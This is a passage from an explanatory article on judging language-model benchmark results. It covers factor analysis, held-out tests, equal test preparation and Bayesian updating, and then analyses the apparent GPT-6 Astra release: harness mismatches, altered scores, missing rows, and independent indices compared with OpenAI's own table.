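Kearns (2025) makes a similar argument about model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, whose abilities don't follow from a known design choice. Developers choose a language model's number of parameters, however, and performance improves fairly predictably with that number. Kearns found that ordinary factor analysis of a public leaderboard produces a dominant factor that looks like a stand-in for model size. Zhu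 reports that when Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which then influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and described the data more simply. It also predicted scores on tests it had not been fitted to better than methods that estimate capabilities from scaling laws without allowing for measurement error.

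The general factor could be real despite its link with size. Size may make models more able, just as training makes runners faster, and a runner's speed is real even if hours of training predict it. But Kearns's result undermines the inference from "one factor explains most of the variance" to "models have one ability", because an increase in size could raise several separate abilities together.

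The studies use different data and different definitions of variance, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (safety) | 134 | 8 | 47% |

### Why correlations can't separate the explanations

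More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the score of model $m$ on benchmark $k$ is

$$\text{score}_{mk} = c_m + u_{mk}$$

where $c_m$ is something that affects all of the model's scores and $u_{mk}$ is specific to one benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

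If $c$ has three times the variance of $u$, every correlation is 0.75. This $c$ could be a general ability, but it could also be the developer's budget, if richer developers do more separate work on every skill, or the amount of practice the model had on published tests. The correlations and principal components would be identical in all three cases.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer explains that in 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to account for it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce this pattern without any general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test uses a random 60 of them, two tests will share 36 on average, and their scores will correlate at about 0.6.

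To tell the explanations apart, researchers can use tests that the developer couldn't have prepared for, or give all the models the same preparation.

### Held-out tests and tests made after training

A held-out test uses tasks that the developer could neither train on nor choose based on the results. Statisticians also call data "held-out" when they withhold it from their own predictions, which is the sense used in the studies by Zhu and by Krumdick and colleagues. The models' developers may still have known those benchmarks well.

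Testers can keep a test secret, or write it after the developer has finished training, but neither method is perfect. Testing a model through its developer's own service means sending the developer the questions, so a secret test is only certain to be secret the first time. A test written after training rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have been trained on the same type of task. For example, a mathematics contest has new problems every year, but they are similar in style and difficulty to earlier ones. A model trained on thousands of old problems could do well on the new ones and still be poor at other mathematics.

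Comparing results on tests that differ from the published one to varying degrees can help. Suppose N scores 63% on the published abstract puzzles, 60% on new puzzles of the same type, and 30% on puzzles that use a different kind of rule, while P scores 18%, 18% and 16%. N's score barely falls on the new puzzles, so it hasn't simply memorised answers. But its gain over P falls from 45 points to 14 on the puzzles with a different kind of rule, so most of the improvement is specific to one type of puzzle.

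Epoch AI proposes distinguishing the deep and contingent worlds by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the general factor seem more common than they are.

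Haznitrama and colleagues ran something fairly close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a matrix of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. If the standard benchmarks measured only targeted training, their scores should not have correlated so strongly with scores on such unfamiliar tasks.

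One version, matrix puzzles presented as images, didn't fit the pattern. Scores on it correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, which suggests a separate visual ability. However, the 0.87 comes from six models, and if the 0.09 comes from all ten, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The tests also weren't truly held out, because the original tests are decades old and the image puzzles come from a public dataset.

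### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test task from training on the test data. Training on the test data means training the model on the actual questions, which is cheating or at least an error. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a test involves, for example by including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They don't regard this as malpractice, but it makes comparisons unfair if one developer does more of it than another.

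It is usually impossible to find out how much each developer trained its model on relevant tasks. One solution is to give every model the same training on those tasks before testing it. Models that have already had such training should gain little from this, while the others should catch up.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the adjustment on MMLU, a knowledge test. Before the adjustment, newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Afterwards, they found that old and new models followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy. The newer models' apparent efficiency had come from familiarity with the task. Newer models that used more computation were still better, so the result doesn't mean that progress had stopped.

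Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the adjustment also largely removed the sudden jumps known as emergent abilities, including jumps that the scoring rule couldn't explain. After the extra training, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at much smaller model sizes. Smaller models may already have had some of the knowledge but been unable to use it on the test.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without preparation, benchmarks gave conflicting rankings of the models, even when they were meant to test similar skills. When the models received the same preparation for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much more closely. The table of scores also became "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model and one per benchmark were enough to reproduce almost all of it.

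This is the best evidence so far that unequal preparation causes many mixed profiles and that something close to a single dimension underlies them. However, the researchers measured what they call a model's potential, while most people use models without further preparation.

Equal preparation also has a practical problem, because the result can depend on the choice of training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

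They developed an alternative that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, without being given the correct answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer to each. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to particular questions, they trained it on half of a test and scored it on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

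Wang and Heckel applied this to a base model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions that other groups had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, those versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat some of the further-trained versions. One exception was a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It stayed ahead, so its extra training seems to have added some real ability.

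There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The 27-point gap is between scores from different papers, so some of it may be due to differences in harness. The preparation is also a form of reinforcement learning, the general method that produced several of the improved versions, so it may have given the base model some of the ability that the others already had. In that case, equal scores afterwards wouldn't show that the base model had the ability beforehand.

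In the running example, testers could give N, R and P the same practice on abstract puzzles. Suppose N then rises from 63% to 66%, R from 45% to 62%, and P from 18% to 38%. N's lead over R shrinks from 18 points to 4, so most of that lead came from preparation. N keeps most of its gain over P, which shrinks from 45 points to 28. Testers would need permission to train all three models, which developers of closed models may not give.

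### Updating on published and held-out results

A reader who has both kinds of result can combine them with Bayes' rule. Take three hypotheses about N and P. "General gain" means that N has improved in ways that carry over to tests its developer didn't prepare for, whether through one ability or several. "Targeted training" means that N improved mainly on the published tests, and "no gain" means that it didn't improve at all. If $E$ is a result, the updated probability of hypothesis $H_i$ is

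$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

The likelihood $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of seeing result $E$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true. All the starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented.

| | General gain | Targeted training | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of ten gains on ten published rows | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
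| Probability after the published rows | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of four gains on four held-out tests | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Probability after the held-out tests | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

For the published rows, multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.18 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.59, gives the probabilities in the third line. The last line repeats the calculation, starting from those probabilities.

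The likelihoods for "no gain" come from treating each test as a coin toss, so four gains out of four would happen about 6% of the time. Ten out of ten would be far rarer if the developer had chosen the benchmarks in advance, but a developer who ran 13 and reported only the best ten could show ten gains about 5% of the time.

The ten published gains almost rule out "no gain", but they do little to distinguish general gain from targeted training. Their likelihood is 0.8 under general gain and 0.6 under targeted training, so they change the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.3. The four held-out gains change those odds by a factor of 7.

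If N had made the same ten published gains but improved on only one of the four held-out tests, the evidence would instead strongly favor targeted training. With likelihoods of 0.02 for general gain, 0.4 for targeted training and 0.25 for no gain, the final probabilities would be 0.10, 0.87 and 0.03.

The result depends more on some of these assumptions than on others. Swapping the starting probabilities of general gain and targeted training lowers the final probability of general gain from 0.94 to 0.85. Changing the likelihood of 0.1 can have a larger effect. That figure is based on the assumption that preparing for the published tests would rarely help on the held-out ones. If the held-out tests were new questions of a familiar type, 0.5 might be more realistic, which would lower the final probability from 0.94 to 0.76.

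## Judging a real release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI also declared the start of "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.

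The announcement ends with a table of 40 rows. Six concern alignment, such as whether the model stays within its instructions, and the other 34 concern capability. For 26 of those 34, the table also gives a score for at least one model from Anthropic or Google. Astra leads on 20 of the 26, ties on one and trails on five, so its profile is mixed, though much stronger than N's. The table below gives seven of the rows as OpenAI printed them, in percent.

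| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 99.9 | 7.8 | 30.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest tier) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 (Claude Fable 5.1 and 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (terminal tasks) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
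| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 53.3 | 47.5 | 53.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2 | – | 65.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

### Two harnesses in one row

The most striking row, ARC-AGI-3, compares scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

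TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage put the two figures side by side without mentioning this. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described the effect of retaining reasoning and compressing conversations with Sol. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, Sol would score about 23% on OpenAI's harness, and Astra's gain would still be very large.

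Astra's lead over other companies' models is harder to judge. Astra scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on the Standard harness. But Strands Agents, an agent software vendor, says that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with Strands' own harness. If this unverified claim is true, Astra has no lead over Opus 5 when each model uses a harness that suits it.

OpenAI's table also reports the best score across effort settings. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% at launch, which is ARC Prize's result for maximum effort. The later 99.9% is the result for high effort, two settings below maximum. The effort setting hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, where all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and low effort did worse than no reasoning.

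### Checking the other rows

The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit. A model that completes seven tenths of every task would score 70% under this rule and 0% if only finished tasks counted. An earlier score of 20.6% counted only fully completed tasks, so the difference between it and 72.6% doesn't measure progress. The comparison within the row looks sound because the benchmark's makers ran the Claude models under the official settings. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points.

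FrontierMath Tier 4 has a different problem, which is that it is small. The percentages are consistent with 41 scored problems, of which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. By the simple formula, that 9.8-point gap is 1.7 standard errors. Comparing the models problem by problem would not make the gap significant either. If Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, they differ on four problems, all in Astra's favor, and four flips of a fair coin would all land the same way about 12% of the time. The only other possible split, 5 to 1, is weaker evidence. The row is therefore a tie with Fable 5.1, although OpenAI is right that Astra has saturated the test.

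Astra's 2.5-point gain over Sol on ARC-AGI-2 would be statistically significant only if the benchmark had about 700 tasks, far more than it has. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, so Astra's score of 96.0% is one or two questions better than the 95.3% of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The footnotes reveal several mismatches:

- On FrontierCode, Astra had extra instructions on writing clean code. OpenAI says that it did not optimise them for the test.
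- On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, the Claude scores come from a version with three modifications.
- On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol. The Fable scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.
- On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused.

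OpenAI also changed some of the scores after publishing them. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that OpenAI had briefly altered Sol's and Fable 5.1's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, which made Astra look much better by comparison. Sol's score on a test built from recent security flaws went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and by 5 September it was back at 5.5%. According to a footnote now on the page, the lower score is an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. The higher score is safer to use because it gives the smaller gain for Astra, which scored 39.0%, though the gain is large with either score.

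### Missing scores

Sol has a score on 33 of the 34 capability rows. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra has its largest deficit, 7.8 points. The test has about 2,500 questions, so that deficit is more than five standard errors by the simple formula.

No footnote explains the missing score. OpenAI may never have run Sol with the same tools, or Sol may have scored higher than Astra. The second possibility is plausible because Astra's 57.2% is no better than the scores of two older models with tools. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. But Pro versions use more computation per question, so the fair comparison would be with GPT-6 Astra Pro, which is not in the table. The row therefore gives no evidence of improvement, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have stayed at the same level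 on this kind of question since spring.

Eight capability rows give no scores for rival models. For three biology and chemistry tests, OpenAI explains that Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions. That is a good reason to leave those two models out, but it doesn't explain why the cells for Opus 5 and Gemini are also empty.

The choice of which rivals to include in a table also affects how large a lead looks. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads its closest rival, Fable 5.1, by 10 points on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test and found Astra at 69% and xAI's Grok 4.6 at 67%. OpenAI's table has no column for Grok, so it may make Astra's lead look wider than it is.

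The same independent tests include a result missing from OpenAI's table. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's own dataset, tests professional tasks in 44 occupations. Astra's rating is about 45 Elo points below Sol's, which on the usual Elo scale means Sol's work would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may stop working too soon.

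### Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI's table has scores for both Astra and Fable 5.1 on 15 capability benchmarks, not counting an index that averages other tests. Astra beats Fable 5.1 on 14 of them. Its mean lead is 5.3 points, with an effect size of 0.98, and eliminating that lead would require removing ten of the 15 benchmarks. Astra would easily pass all three of Oh's tests.

If we drop the five rows with mismatched conditions, two of which are from FrontierCode, ten remain. Astra wins nine of them, and its average margin across all ten is 4.7 points, so the mismatches described in the footnotes don't explain its lead.

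The choice of benchmarks might explain why Astra came first on almost all the tests OpenAI selected. The row left out above is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1, an index whose tests an independent firm selected. Astra scored 61.2 on it, fourth among the six models in the table, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that result.

Artificial Analysis then revised its index twice within days of the release. In its 4 September update, it reported results on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, where Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. On 7 September, it upgraded Terminal-Bench to version 4.0 and added its version of AutomationBench. Astra leads on all three tests.

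| Version of the index | Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, in OpenAI's table | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| 4.3, from 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Astra went from 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 to level with it, and its lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, because the mix of tests changed. The firm describes the changes as part of a longer rollout, and there is no sign that it made them to help OpenAI. The newer version has some advantages, including a private test set for AutomationBench. But whether Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra depends on which version is used.

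Epoch AI's index, the other broad outside measure, put Astra at 167, a record, and Fable 5.1 at 165. The intervals for recent top models extend about 3 points in each direction, so this index can't separate the two either. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on version 4.3 of its own index at about 40% of the cost per task.

### Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra scored higher than Sol on all 33 capability rows where both have scores. The median gain is 6.9 points, and 11 gains are under 3 points. Correcting the ARC-AGI-3 row for the harness and the security row for the turn limit shrinks both gains but reverses neither.

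A clean sweep on rows that the developer chose is less impressive than it looks, so the results from Artificial Analysis are a useful check. Three of the benchmarks appear in both sets of results:

| Benchmark | OpenAI: Astra, Sol | Artificial Analysis: Astra, Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9, 37.3 | 59, 40 |
| AutomationBench (different versions) | 41.4, 18.1 | 69, 60 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.1, 72.7 | 68, 72 |

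In outside tests, the large gain on Terminal-Bench is almost unchanged, the gain on AutomationBench is smaller, and the gain on DeepSWE becomes a loss. Astra also scored below its predecessor in outside testing on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis found that Sol was still better at presentation in long office projects, although Astra's overall rating on that test rose by about 90 Elo points. The rate at which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance fell from 92% to 51%.

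Epoch AI's index shows a similarly broad gain. Sol scored 161.1 in the edition published just before Astra's release, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. Astra scored 167, about 6 points higher. The two scores come from different editions, which could shift the gap by a point or so.

### Problems with no answers to memorise

These gains could still come from training on tasks that resemble the tests. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". The relevant evidence is in the rows whose answers did not exist when OpenAI trained the model.

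OpenAI had this concern about its own security results, because the flaws in ExploitBench were old enough to appear in training data. Astra scored 100% on that test and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, dating from June to August 2026. Astra's training data ends in April. Astra scored 39.0% on the new flaws, against 11.5% for Sol at the more generous setting. Astra still scored higher than Sol, but OpenAI wrote the test itself and 20 flaws is a small sample.

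FrontierMath Erdős is better protected against memorisation, because all 68 of its problems were unsolved in August 2026. The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. The model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of Astra and four other models on these terms. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 solved none. This is very weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the others, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, there would be a 50% chance that one model solved both.

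Epoch AI's further attempts show that Astra's two solutions weren't luck. Across all runs, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four out of four. It also solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch AI doesn't count these extra solutions towards the score, because the budgets were larger and the set-up varied. The extra solutions also can't show that Astra is better than Sol or Fable 5.1, because those models got no extra attempts.

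Targeted training alone therefore seems a poor explanation for Astra's gains in mathematics and security. It is less clear whether the same is true for office work. Astra improved on the private version of AutomationBench, which is consistent with a real gain, but did worse on GDPval-AA, which covers a wider range of professional tasks.

### Astra and the trend line

Astra's 167 is 1.7 points above the value that Epoch AI's trend line gives for its release date, well inside the prediction interval.

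The jump from Sol to Astra overstates the pace of progress. Six points in eight weeks is about 39 points a year, nearly three times the usual rate of 14. But Sol was behind the frontier when it came out. Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 a month earlier, and Sol fell about 2 points below the trend line. From Fable 5 to Astra, the frontier rose 4.5 points in 86 days, while the trend line predicts 3.3. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score.

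ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in capability. That description is fair for ARC-AGI-3, but an index built from many benchmarks shows no such step. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

### Results since October

By late November 2026, OpenAI had replaced the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks it as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The same page gives the original Astra a score of 57 on the version of the index then in use. The model's scores of 61, 53 and 57 come from three versions of the index, so they don't show a decline and a recovery.

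The newer results on the Erdős problems are more informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting any solution, with or without AI. Many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month from an unreleased model. The mathematician who chose the problems estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre as of August.

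These solutions came from other systems with unknown budgets, so they don't change Astra's score or its standing against Sol. They strengthen the case that AI's mathematical ability is rising, but they also make the benchmark less useful for later models, whose training data may contain the proofs. To address this, Epoch AI leaves out any problem solved before a model's training data cutoff.

### Three verdicts

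Astra was, with about 90% confidence, one of the two strongest publicly announced models in early September 2026. The claim that it was better overall than Fable 5.1 deserves only about 60% confidence. OpenAI's reported results clearly favour Astra, but one outside index scored the two models equally after a revision, and the other separated them by less than its margin of error. Fable 5.1 was the better choice for expert questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. This evidence is too old to support a claim that Astra is the best model now.

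GPT-6 Astra almost certainly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, with confidence of about 95%. The evidence includes independent tests, the discovery of new security flaws, and a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 under matched conditions. However, Sol did better on two of the independent tests. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because one index put it at 0.3 points before a revision and 6 points after.

We can be about 99% confident that the field is advancing, though nearly all of that confidence comes from three years of earlier models. Astra fits the existing trend and is little evidence that progress has sped up, so the probability of a recent acceleration should stay close to what it was before the release.

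The evidence supports the conclusion that, at its release, GPT-6 Astra was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol and led on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, but scored about level with Claude Fable 5.1 on independent indices.

This summary overstates the evidence: "GPT-6 Astra is the world's most intelligent model, and its leap from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 proves that AI progress is accelerating."
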